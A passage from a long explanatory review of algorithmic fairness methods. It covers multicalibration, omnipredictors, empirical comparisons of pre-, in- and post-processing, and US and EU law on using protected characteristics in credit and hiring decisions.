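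where m_g is 1 for members of g and 0 for everyone else. Approving someone with score R has an expected cost of (1 − R)(1 + s), and refusing them costs R. The bank should therefore approve when

R > (1 + s)/(2 + s).

Suppose group A has a price of 0.5 and contains 40% of defaulters, while group B has a price of −0.2 and contains 50%. These two prices determine four thresholds.

| Member of | Surcharge s | Threshold |
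|---|---|---|
| Neither group | −0.1 | 0.47 |
| A only | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| B only | −0.3 | 0.41 |
| Both groups | 0.2 | 0.55 |

The algorithm adjusts the penalties for violating the fairness constraints much as the reductions approach does, but at each step it recalculates thresholds instead of training a new model. The final decision rule is again a random mixture, so chance can decide some outcomes.

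The bank can run this algorithm without knowing which applicants repaid. The algorithm treats the scores as true probabilities, so 100 approved applicants with a score of 0.7 count as 30 false positives. The bank needs only a modest sample of applicants' features and group memberships.

These estimates are only reliable if the score is right on average for the relevant sets of people. Globus-Harris and colleagues require multicalibration against four collections:

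- **The groups G.** This makes the estimated outcomes in each group accurate.
- **The models in H.** The estimated error of every rival model is then close to its real error.
- **The intersections of G and H.** These are needed to estimate each rival's false positive rate in each group.
- **All threshold rules of the form above.** The corrected rule's own estimated error rates are then close to its real ones. If the groups do not overlap, multicalibration on G already ensures this.

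The proof uses the score in place of the true probabilities twice. The first time, it estimates how well the best fair model in H performs, including the prices for any disparity. The corrected rule has the lowest possible value of this estimate, so by the score's reckoning it is at least as good. The proof then converts the corrected rule's estimated error back into a real one. If the multicalibration error is α, the corrected rule's error rate exceeds that of the best fair model in H by at most

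5α + 4√α.

The disparity can also exceed the tolerance, by an amount that shrinks with α. Because of the square root, the bound is weak unless α is tiny. With an α of 0.01, the bound allows 45 extra percentage points of error, and limiting the extra error to about four points requires an α of 0.0001.

The constraint also allows larger gaps for small groups. If a group's defaulters make up 1% of the population, a gap of 50 points in its false positive rate counts as half a point. Globus-Harris and colleagues weight gaps this way because error rates in small groups are hard to estimate, but a bank that wanted to protect such a group would need a much smaller γ.

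A preliminary test of the algorithm used census data from Pennsylvania, with groups defined by sex and by detailed race categories. The score came from an ordinary boosted-tree model with no guarantee of multicalibration. After 2,000 steps, the largest disparity was 0.0098, just within the tolerance of 0.01, and the error rate was 19.9%. The method can therefore work without the conditions its theory assumes, although this test covered only one dataset.

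### More kinds of decision, but separate groups

In *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization*, Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022) independently studied a broader problem, in which decisions need not be yes or no. For example, a bank might choose the size of each loan, subject to a budget. Even a budget rules out ordinary omnipredictors, which base each decision on one person's score, because whether the bank can afford a loan depends on how much it lends to everyone else.

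Their solution is to simulate outcomes. The bank takes a sample of applicants without labels, pretends that each one repays with a probability equal to their score, and finds the best decisions for this simulated population. Hu and colleagues prove that these decisions are also nearly optimal in reality, compared with the models in H that meet the constraints. What the score must satisfy depends on the task. In every case it must be calibrated within each group, and there is one further condition:

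| Losses and constraints | Further condition within each group |
|---|---|
| Squared or absolute error, with a budget, demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds | Right on average when weighted by the decisions of any model in H |
| Other convex losses and constraints that change at a limited rate | Multicalibrated on H |
| Non-convex losses and constraints, with a finite list of possible decisions | Right on average among the people to whom any model in H assigns the same decision |

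For the most common fairness criteria, then, full multicalibration on H is more than the bank needs.

The method assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one group. If groups overlap, the bank must treat every combination of memberships as a separate group, so the data and computation required can grow exponentially with the number of original groups. Globus-Harris and colleagues avoid this growth by limiting their method to classification error and a few fairness criteria. Their method would work better for a lender with ten overlapping characteristics and a yes-or-no decision. Hu and colleagues' method suits a lender that sets loan sizes for a few separate groups.

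### Does an omnipredictor have to be fair?

Most methods for building omnipredictors use multicalibration or a similar condition. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an omnipredictor does not need to satisfy any such condition. Its average score does not even have to equal the overall share of positive outcomes, a property called accuracy in expectation.

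In their example, each person has several yes-or-no features, each set by a coin flip, and the outcome is positive exactly when an odd number of features are "yes". The class H contains only rules that look at one feature. No single feature helps predict the outcome, so a score of 1/2 for everyone is multicalibrated on H and is an omnipredictor. Raising the score to 1 for everyone with a positive outcome, and leaving the rest at 1/2, moves scores only towards the true outcomes. This cannot increase the loss, so the new score is still an omnipredictor. But its average is 75%, while only 50% of outcomes are positive.

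The result is different for a stronger property called loss outcome indistinguishability. For each loss and each rival model, the difference between the rival's loss and the loss from decisions based on the score must be nearly the same with real outcomes as with outcomes simulated from the score. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this property is equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy, in which the score is calibrated overall and right on average for the sets of people that the rival models pick out. Earlier work had shown that multicalibration itself is necessary for swap omniprediction, where the score must compete with a different rival at each score value.

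The stronger property matters more for fairness. If a bank used the distorted score from the example to estimate false positives without labels, it would predict that approving everyone would lead to bad loans for 25% of applicants, when the real figure is 50%. Hu and colleagues also give counterexamples showing that, under constraints, the conditions must hold within each group, not just across the whole population. An omnipredictor built only to minimise losses is therefore not a safe starting point for a fairness correction.

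### How much data multicalibration needs

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that keeping multicalibration error to ε takes a number of records proportional to 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the number of groups grows even slowly as ε shrinks. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many records. Ordinary calibration needs only about 1/ε², because giving everyone the overall average outcome as their score is enough. A fixed list of k groups also needs about 1/ε², because the bank can calculate the average outcome for each combination of group memberships, but the number of records may then have to grow in proportion to 2^k.

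The methods that first reached the 1/ε³ rate produced random scores, so two identical applicants could receive different ones. Fixing each person's score can ruin the calibration. Suppose half of applicants always repay and the other half never do. A lottery gives each reliable payer a score of 2/3 with probability two-thirds and 1/3 otherwise, and swaps these probabilities for the defaulters. The resulting scores are perfectly calibrated, but if the bank always gives each type the same one of these two scores, the average calibration error is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, solved this problem by restricting the lottery more tightly for people whose features appear often in the data. Their method gives everyone a fixed score and needs no more records than the random methods, apart from logarithmic factors.

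Large classes of groups require more data if the search relies on an ordinary learning algorithm. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that about d/ε³ records are enough for such a search, where d is the VC dimension of the class, and that for a wide range of d no method of this kind can do substantially better. With unlimited computation, 1/ε³ + d/ε² records would be enough. The paper also proves that for some classes, learning a multicalibrated score is easier than calculating the multicalibration error of a score someone else trained.

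These rates make Globus-Harris and colleagues' guarantee hard to use directly. Limiting the excess error to four points requires an α of 0.0001, which makes 1/α³ a trillion. Most datasets need less than the worst-case theory implies, but a bank with a few hundred thousand records cannot rely on the theorem alone.

### Does ordinary training already achieve it?

Ordinary training might produce multicalibration without the shifting algorithm. Correcting a group's wrong scores would lower the squared error, so a flexible enough, fully trained model would already include the correction. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves a version of this for groups that smaller networks can define. But the proof assumes that training finds the best possible large network, which no known algorithm can guarantee.

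Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two language and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. On tabular data, simple neural networks were already so well calibrated that the algorithms did not improve the result for the worst-calibrated group. The algorithms helped models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, as well as large image and language models. However, the algorithms were very sensitive to their settings, and standard recalibration of the whole population sometimes worked almost as well.

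Multicalibrating a model also takes data that could have been used to train it, and *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) questions whether this is always worthwhile. However, *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) finds that minimising a loss once often fails to produce multicalibration, whereas its own post-processing method produces it reliably. Similarly, in a simulation in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), random forests often had lower overall error than a linear model but no less bias within subgroups.

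A bank with tabular data should therefore measure calibration in its main groups before deciding to correct the score. Good calibration there would not be enough to satisfy Globus-Harris and colleagues' theorem, which also requires the score to be right for the people whom each rival model would approve. Hansen and colleagues mostly used groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex and age. Simpler forms of calibration can still help a later correction. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) reports that post-processing produced fairer classifiers when the predictors were calibrated than when they were not.

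### Choosing groups and models before training

Multicalibration takes groups into account in the first stage without imposing parity between them. The model must predict accurately within each group, and the bank decides later whether to equalise approval rates or error rates, and how strictly. The pipeline still has two stages, but the first differs from ordinary accuracy-driven training because the bank must choose the groups and the class H before it trains the score. If it later wants to protect a group it did not include, the guarantee does not apply to that group.

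This approach resolves Woodworth and colleagues' second counterexample, in which a scorecard limited to one input used only the group label. Multicalibration on groups defined by both the group label and employment would separate people with steady jobs from those without, and group thresholds could then produce the best fair rule. But the corrected score needs two inputs, so a bank limited to one, perhaps because staff calculate the score by hand, still has to impose the fairness constraint during training.

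If every fair model in the class H performs badly, the corrected score can do equally badly and still meet the accuracy guarantee. A larger class makes the guarantee more useful, but it also makes multicalibration harder to achieve.

Globus-Harris and colleagues also assume that the training data represent the population and that the bank may legally consider group membership. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration does not address unfair data. If half of the repayers in a group are wrongly recorded as not repaying, a score that is multicalibrated on those records gives 0.4 to a person whose true chance of repaying is 80%. The label-free correction would treat 0.4 as the true chance, so the error rates it calculated would not reveal the mistake.

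## What experiments comparing the three families found

In theory, correcting a score after training loses nothing if the score is good enough, but can make a poor score useless. Experiments are needed to show which case is typical of models trained on real data. Most published research is of limited help because it tests one family at a time. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), the review of 341 publications mentioned earlier, counted only 70 that used more than one type of method. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) lists seven earlier benchmarks, four of which included no post-processing.

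### Two faults in older comparisons

Cruz and Hardt argue that even researchers who included post-processing often compared it on unequal terms.

Comparisons have typically held post-processing to a stricter standard than the other two families. Researchers made it equalise error rates exactly, whereas pre-processing and in-processing usually leave some disparity. A simple search finds the exact solution, and popular software packages did not support looser tolerances. In the example of the bank with four score values, exact equalized odds limits accuracy to 66.7%. Allowing a gap of five percentage points, using the relaxed linear programme described under post-processing, raises accuracy to 67.2%. A rival method with the same gap and 67% accuracy would therefore beat exact post-processing but not post-processing with the same tolerance.

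The other fault is comparing methods that use different underlying models. Suppose a researcher compares boosted trees trained under a fairness constraint with a logistic regression that has a separate threshold for each group. Boosted trees usually predict outcomes in tabular data better, so they may get better results even if the constraint is a poor way to achieve fairness.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt reverse post-processing, a step they call unprocessing, to separate the quality of a score from the effect of a constraint. They take a constrained model's score and choose new thresholds for each group that maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. If π_r(f) is the best decision rule that group thresholds on model f's score can produce with an equalized odds gap of at most r, then π₀(f) is ordinary post-processing and π_∞(f) is unprocessing.

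Suppose constrained training has added 0.2 to the score of everyone in the bank's group 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank now approves group 1 members whose original score was 0.4 or more, and its decisions have 67% accuracy and a gap of 3.3 points. Unprocessing would raise group 1's threshold to 0.7, now the most accurate one, and so restore the original decisions, with 70% accuracy and a gap of 33.3 points. If training had scrambled the order of the scores within group 1, no threshold could restore the accuracy. A model's accuracy after unprocessing therefore measures how informative its score is.

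Unprocessing hardly changes a model trained without fairness constraints. Such a model's scores are roughly calibrated, so the best threshold depends only on the relative weights of false positives and false negatives and is about the same for every group.

Unprocessing makes it possible to compare models that differ in both accuracy and gap. Suppose model A is 80% accurate with a gap of 30 points, and constrained model B is 76% accurate with a gap of five. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy only to 78%, B's score is less informative than A's. Cruz and Hardt hypothesized that A, post-processed to a gap of five points, would then be at least as accurate as B. Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples show that this can fail, so the hypothesis needed testing.

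### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt trained boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression models, both in the ordinary way and with every compatible fairness method from a list of five. Two of these were pre-processing methods: Zemel and colleagues' learned representations, and the correlation remover, which subtracts from each feature whatever a linear model can predict from the protected attribute. The other three were in-processing methods: FairGBM and the two versions of Agarwal and colleagues' reductions approach, one randomised and one using a grid search. For each of the 20 resulting pairings, they trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings, or 1,000 models per evaluation.

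The data came from six datasets. Five were prediction tasks from a 2018 US census survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each and race as the protected attribute. Cruz and Hardt ran each task once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest. The sixth dataset was a survey of medical expenditure covering about 49,000 people in three groups. In total there were 11 evaluations and 11,000 models. For the census tasks, the procedure had four steps:

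1. Train 1,000 models on 60% of the records.
2. Unprocess all of them on another 20%, and select the one with the highest accuracy.
3. Set group thresholds on that model's score for each tolerance from zero up to the model's own gap, in steps of one percentage point.
4. Compare the results with the 1,000 original models on the remaining 20%.

In all 11 evaluations, the selected model, once post-processed, matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals, although fairness was not a selection criterion.

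Some of the 11 evaluations are more demanding than others. With two racial groups, the most accurate models for predicting employment and changes of address had gaps below one percentage point, so there was almost nothing to correct. Cruz and Hardt advise against using these two tasks with only two groups. The confidence intervals on the medical survey were wide enough to hide a modest advantage for another method. The income task provides the strongest evidence, because the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points with four groups and 16 with two.

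The underlying model also matters a lot. On the income and insurance tasks with four groups, no model built on logistic regression achieved the high accuracy and low disparity of the best methods. A researcher who post-processed only a logistic regression would have concluded that post-processing performs badly.

Without post-processing, the randomised reductions approach and FairGBM had the best trade-offs among the fairness methods. When Cruz and Hardt unprocessed these models on the income task, the models' accuracy and disparity overlapped with those of ordinary models. The fairness constraint seems mainly to have shifted the groups' effective thresholds and left the scores about as informative as before.

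### When the best score came from a fairness method

On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the selected model had itself been through a fairness method.

| Task | Records | Most accurate model after unprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Ordinary boosted trees |
| Health insurance coverage | 1.1 million | Ordinary boosted trees |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | Boosted trees with the correlation remover |
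| Employment | 2.3 million | Boosted trees with the correlation remover |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Boosted trees with the grid search |

The experiment therefore supports training many models, with and without fairness methods, keeping the one with the most informative score, and then setting group thresholds. This differs slightly from the pure two-stage pipeline. A bank that trained only ordinary models might have started with a somewhat worse score on those three tasks.

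Cruz and Hardt reason that a fairness method can do best in this comparison only by finding a more accurate score. They suggest extra computation as one possible cause, and cite research in which fairness constraints helped models learn from noisy labels or handle changes in the population. Chance may also be a cause, because five of the six pairings that used boosted trees included a fairness method. If all six were equally good, one of those five would usually come first.

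Both versions of the reductions approach took ten to a hundred times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees. Pre-processing took longer than ordinary training but stayed within the same order of magnitude, and FairGBM added relatively little time. Solving the linear programme for the group thresholds usually took a few seconds. The whole experiment used 20,526 processor hours, or about two weeks on a 64-core machine.

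Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, five fairness methods and one criterion, equalized odds. They note that researchers have proposed far more methods than have usable code. Their post-processing also needed each person's group at decision time. Because boosted trees were always available, the experiment provides little evidence about a bank that must use a five-feature scorecard, the case where in-processing has its clearest theoretical advantage.

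### One network for every method

Experiments can also rule out the underlying model as an explanation by using the same one throughout. Zeng and colleagues trained the same small neural network with nine fairness methods on data about census income, reoffending (COMPAS) and law school admissions. The goal was demographic parity, and they repeated each test 50 times. Three of the methods were their own resampling, cost-sensitive training and group thresholds, all designed to reach the same optimal rule. The other six were existing methods, two from each family.

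Their own three methods came about equally close to the requested gap on new data. The table gives averages in percentage points.

| Dataset | Requested gap | Resampling (pre-) | Cost-sensitive training (in-) | Group thresholds (post-) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Census income | 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| COMPAS | 0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS | 6 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
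| Law school | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The three post-processing methods performed about equally well, because all of them estimate the same optimal classifier. Performance varied more within the other two families. Among the pre-processing methods, the disparate impact remover did not reach parity, and a method that adds synthetic positive records for the disadvantaged group lost more accuracy than resampling at every level of disparity. Among the in-processing methods, adversarial training did not get close to parity, and a penalty method that uses smooth estimates of the score distributions lost accuracy abruptly as the disparity approached zero.

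A ranking of the families therefore depends on which methods represent them. In-processing would look worse if it were represented by adversarial training than by cost-sensitive training. The choice of method matters less for post-processing, at least for demographic parity.

### Decisions or scores

The kind of output also affects the ranking. In the ABCFair benchmark, Defrance and colleagues used neural networks to compare four pre-processing methods, five in-processing methods and Cruz and Hardt's group thresholds. They measured disparity as the relative difference between any group's rate and the overall rate, so a limit of 0.1 allows a group's approval rate to be up to 10% higher or lower than the overall rate.

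One test involved predicting health insurance coverage with demographic parity for sex, age and race, each considered separately. Only group thresholds, with 78.3% accuracy, and the randomised reductions approach, with 72.3%, met a disparity limit of 0.3. An ordinary model was 78.8% accurate. At a limit of 0.1, group thresholds were 77.5% accurate and the reductions approach was 49.6% accurate.

The order of the methods changed when Defrance and colleagues required equal average scores instead of equal approval rates. For this comparison they measured performance by AUC, which shows how well a model ranks people with positive outcomes above those with negative ones. One in-processing penalty kept the AUC at 0.81, the same as the ordinary model, at every fairness limit they tried, while group thresholds gave 0.68 to 0.70.

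Much of this loss comes from turning scores into decisions. The bank's four-valued score has an AUC of 0.75, which falls to 0.70 if the bank replaces the scores with yes-or-no decisions at a common threshold of 0.5, even without any fairness adjustment. In the benchmark, group thresholds had a low AUC even at limits loose enough for the ordinary model to meet. The randomised reductions approach, an in-processing method that also outputs decisions, did no better, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.71.

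A bank whose loan officers see the score and make the final decision needs a method that adjusts scores, which could be an in-processing penalty or a different kind of post-processing, such as optimal transport.

ABCFair found, as Cruz and Hardt's experiment did, that pre-processing methods had difficulty reaching very low disparity. It also found that two in-processing methods, one of them adversarial, achieved good trade-offs on equal opportunity even though they cannot target it directly. Defrance and colleagues suggest that these methods address bias at a deeper level than the decisions.

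### Noisy and small training data

The theoretical case for post-processing is weakest when the first-stage score is poor, so deliberately distorted training data provide a useful test. Differential privacy limits how much a single person's record can influence what a data holder releases. Changing one record may alter the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a small ε means strong privacy. A data holder can meet this limit by adding random noise to its statistics and then generating artificial records from the noisy statistics.

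In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained three kinds of classifier on such artificial records and tested them on real ones. They used one simulated and three real datasets, eight fairness methods and 12 privacy levels (ε from 0.05 to 20), and repeated everything 20 times.

Pre-processing reduced both disparity and accuracy. Among these methods, learned representations came closest to parity but lost the most accuracy, and they occasionally eliminated one of the two outcomes from the COMPAS data. In-processing kept accuracy close to that of an ordinary model trained on the same artificial records, but reduced disparity less. The grid search made almost no difference. Post-processing had the best trade-offs between accuracy and disparity overall.

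To compare the families, Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined both goals into a single number,

S = √(½(1 − U)² + ½m²),

where U is accuracy or a similar measure of performance and m is the gap in approval rates or true positive rates. Lower values are better. They took the best method from each family in 11,088 matched comparisons. Post-processing had the lower value in 72.8% of comparisons with pre-processing and 79.2% of those with in-processing. The average advantage over pre-processing was 0.02. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, that is equivalent to narrowing a gap of 20 percentage points to about 16.

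This result came from two post-processing methods, equalized odds post-processing and reject option classification. The third, calibrated equalized odds, gave mixed results that depended on the dataset and the criterion, and Angelozzi and Arcolezi left it out of the count. Leaving it out did not inflate the figures, because they reflect the family's best result, which another candidate could only have improved. The figures therefore describe a well-chosen post-processing method, not an average one. The criteria in this comparison did not include differences in accuracy between groups, which fairness methods as a whole made slightly worse.

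Post-processing also had an advantage in the experiment's design, because its rules were set on real records while the other methods had only artificial ones. Angelozzi and Arcolezi therefore repeated the test using privacy-protected records to set those rules, and the ranking stayed the same. They attribute the result to the stage at which each method acts. Pre-processing and in-processing have to learn a correction from distorted features and labels, whereas post-processing uses the predictive information left in the output. A bank with a poor scoring model may thus still do best to correct the model's output, if the same flaws in the data would also impair the other methods.

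Zeng and colleagues' results for COMPAS suggest that sample size affects all three families. When they asked for no gap at all, each of their methods still left a gap of about three percentage points. Angelozzi and Arcolezi's version of COMPAS covers 5,050 people, so a fifth of the records gives about 1,000 for setting post-processing rules, spread across four combinations of group and outcome. In Cruz and Hardt's income task, a fifth of the records is more than 300,000. Small differences between methods on COMPAS therefore deserve little weight. Cruz and Hardt excluded COMPAS because its measurements are biased and some of its features reveal the outcome. They also excluded the widely used German credit data, which cover only 1,000 people from the 1970s and do not let researchers recover each person's sex.

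### How much tuning each method gets

In-processing methods have many settings, and researchers who leave these at their defaults may underestimate how well the methods perform. Group thresholds need no tuning once the score exists. Cruz and Hardt tried 50 random combinations of settings for every pairing, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to explain their result. Angelozzi and Arcolezi mostly used defaults. When they later varied the settings of the two in-processing methods, some trade-offs improved but the ranking of the families did not change.

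Tuning can also make a fairness method look better than it is. Defrance and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing sensible settings was enough to make ordinary models fairer without reducing their performance. If a researcher tunes a new method thoroughly and compares it with an untuned ordinary model, some of the reported gain in fairness may come from the tuning.

### Without the group label

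In the comparisons above, post-processing used each person's group at decision time to apply group thresholds. Defrance and colleagues note that this is often infeasible in practice, partly because of privacy. Post-processing must then estimate group membership with a second model.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, extend the attribute-blind rule described under in-processing to decisions with more than two options, such as which of four income bands to predict. For demographic parity, the rule chooses the option i with the highest value of

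η_i(x) + Σ_a λ_{i,a} (1 − p_a(x)/ω_a).

Here η_i(x) is the probability that option i is correct, p_a(x) is the probability that someone with features x belongs to group a, and ω_a is that group's share of the population. The values λ_{i,a} are positive or negative, depending on which groups receive an option too often. If two groups are equally large and a person is 90% likely to belong to group 1, the term in brackets is −0.8 for group 1 and 0.8 for group 0.

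Errors in estimating group membership weaken the guarantee for post-processing, whereas in-processing doesn't need these estimates to make decisions. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that both approaches converge to the best possible trade-off as their errors shrink. They do not rank the two families because the effectiveness of the methods varied across datasets.

Experiments on two tabular datasets also combined in-processing with post-processing. A network was trained under a constraint until its disparity fell below a set level, and its output was then post-processed. The combination sometimes did slightly better than either method alone, but usually fell between them. The proposed explanation is that in-processing corrects what the model represents internally, while post-processing adjusts only the output.

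Woodworth and colleagues had proposed a similar sequence to guarantee a result with restricted models, not to improve a flexible network. The combined method described under in-processing, which shapes the scores during training to suit the thresholds applied later, did beat ordinary post-processing. The problem may therefore be joining two methods that were designed separately.

### Where in-processing comes out ahead

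In-processing still has the better reputation. In a doctoral thesis from June 2026, Ferrara writes that it typically achieves the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because the model optimises both together. He cites no experiment for this claim. The argument about limited capacity supports it, but only for restricted models.

The clearest experimental evidence comes from image classification. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 methods on three datasets, using five measures of fairness. Pre-processing and in-processing both did significantly better than post-processing, and pre-processing did best. The successful pre-processing methods simply dropped, duplicated or reweighted images to balance the groups.

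However, Yang, Sun and colleagues did not test group thresholds. They considered only techniques designed for images, and classed equalized odds post-processing and reject option classification as methods for tabular data. Their post-processing category included methods that alter the image before it enters an already trained model. The post-processing techniques they tested performed poorly, but this does not show how group thresholds would have performed. They also found that no method was best throughout, and that results differed substantially between datasets and protected attributes.

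Other evidence on in-processing is less favourable. Zietlow and colleagues found levelling down in image classifiers trained with fairness penalties, and *OxonFair* cites a study in which leading in-processing methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training. Cruz and Hardt attribute the success of post-processing to boosted trees coming close to the Bayes-optimal score on tabular data. This explanation may not apply to images and text, which they left to future work.

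### Accuracy on biased labels

Nearly all these comparisons measure accuracy against recorded outcomes that may be biased, a weakness described under pre-processing. Defrance and colleagues examined the effect of this weakness using data on 856 school pupils, which included both the pupils' actual results and human judges' predictions of those results. They trained models on the predictions, which they assumed to be much more biased than the actual results.

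Fairer models were, as usual, less accurate when measured against the human predictions, but they were more accurate when measured against the actual results. Methods with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the human predictions, which were biased, had a worse one on the actual results.

The dataset is small, and the actual results may contain some bias too. But the finding limits when the advice to start from the most accurate model applies. The labels in the census tasks are survey answers about matters such as income and employment, and Defrance and colleagues consider them free of this kind of bias. A bank could not assume the same if its labels record past loan officers' judgements of who was creditworthy, and the model that best predicts those judgements might be the wrong one to select.

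## Using race or sex at the moment of decision

A bank that uses group thresholds has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and has to treat some people with equal scores differently. Reweighing and most in-processing methods need group labels only during training, so the finished model can make decisions without them. For many organisations this difference determines which method they choose, because the law forbids them to set thresholds by race or sex.

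US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, and includes both openly basing decisions on a protected characteristic and deliberately using a proxy for it. Disparate impact arises when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without good justification. Group thresholds reduce unequal impact by treating people differently according to their group.

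### Employment tests in the United States

The clearest ban is in Title VII, the main US law on employment discrimination. A subsection added by Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of, "use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results ..." employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The subsection contains no exception for adjustments that reduce a disparity.

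Congress was responding to a practice much like post-processing for demographic parity. Public employment services had converted job seekers' aptitude test scores into percentiles within their racial group, so a single cut-off selected the same share of each group. A committee of the National Academies had recommended continuing to adjust scores, possibly in this way.

The ban can also catch pre-processing. An employer who applied Feldman and colleagues' repair to a hiring test would be adjusting scores by sex.

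It is less clear whether an employer may use a blind model trained under a fairness constraint. Another subsection prohibits employment practices for which race or sex was a motivating factor, and an employer who trains a model to equalise hiring rates certainly has race or sex in mind. But Title VII also prohibits practices with a disparate impact unless they are job-related and consistent with business necessity, and an employer can be liable for refusing a suitable alternative. A blind constrained model might be such an alternative, but group-specific cut-offs are unlikely to be one, since the employer may not use them.

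### Credit in the United States

Lenders must follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Act. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders, with certain exceptions, from considering a protected characteristic in any system of evaluating creditworthiness. A separate paragraph of the rule bars them from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law permits or requires it. A bank therefore cannot normally use different thresholds for applicants of different races or sexes.

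Age is an exception. A statistically sound scoring system may include it, as long as old age doesn't count against an applicant. Any system may favour applicants aged 62 or over, so the regulation would allow a lower threshold for them.

Another exception used to let lenders run special purpose credit programmes, which could reserve loans for people who shared a characteristic such as race. An April 2026 rule, summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex in this way.

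The same rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The CFPB argues in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that ECOA, unlike Title VII, contains no wording about the effects of a practice. It also worries that liability for effects may lead lenders to consider protected characteristics when they design their policies. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that it contradicts 50 years of consistent congressional, judicial and regulatory authority.

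The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact, but it has held that the Fair Housing Act does, so mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims.

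The new commentary could also create legal risk for in-processing. It still treats neutral criteria as discriminatory if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. An engineer who trains a blind model for demographic parity wants it to approve more members of one group, and the model can do so only through features that correlate with group membership. A court might find that this fits the description, or it might decide that choosing a fairer model from several reasonable ones is ordinary good design.

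### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The CFPB was carrying out an executive order of April 2025, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Other agencies have done the same in their own fields:

- The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
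- The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- The health department has issued a final rule of the same kind, which KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes.

Agencies cannot delete the disparate impact standard for employment, because Congress wrote it into Title VII, but they can interpret it narrowly. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports a June 2026 Justice Department opinion that would limit liability to practices reflecting a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The opinion also treats employment practices as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. Courts do not have to accept this reading. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*,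 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the commission's decades-old hiring guidelines.

States are moving in the other direction. The fair housing organisation NFHA (2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in lending, employment and other fields.

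The federal changes weaken one legal reason for reducing disparities, so a US lender is under less federal pressure to correct its model than it was in 2024. The changes do not legalise group thresholds, which are the most accurate way to correct it.

### Sensitive data in the European Union

In the European Union, the first obstacle is data protection. EU law puts racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and several other characteristics into special categories, which organisations may process only on specific legal grounds. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* provides such a ground for correcting bias. Providers of high-risk AI systems may process special categories of data to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

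1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example through pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives or accesses the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
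6. Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

Until July 2026, the AI Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI. According to the recitals, bias can also result from a user's actions. In January, European data protection authorities recommended keeping the requirement of strict necessity, according to the National Law Review, and the final text keeps it. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

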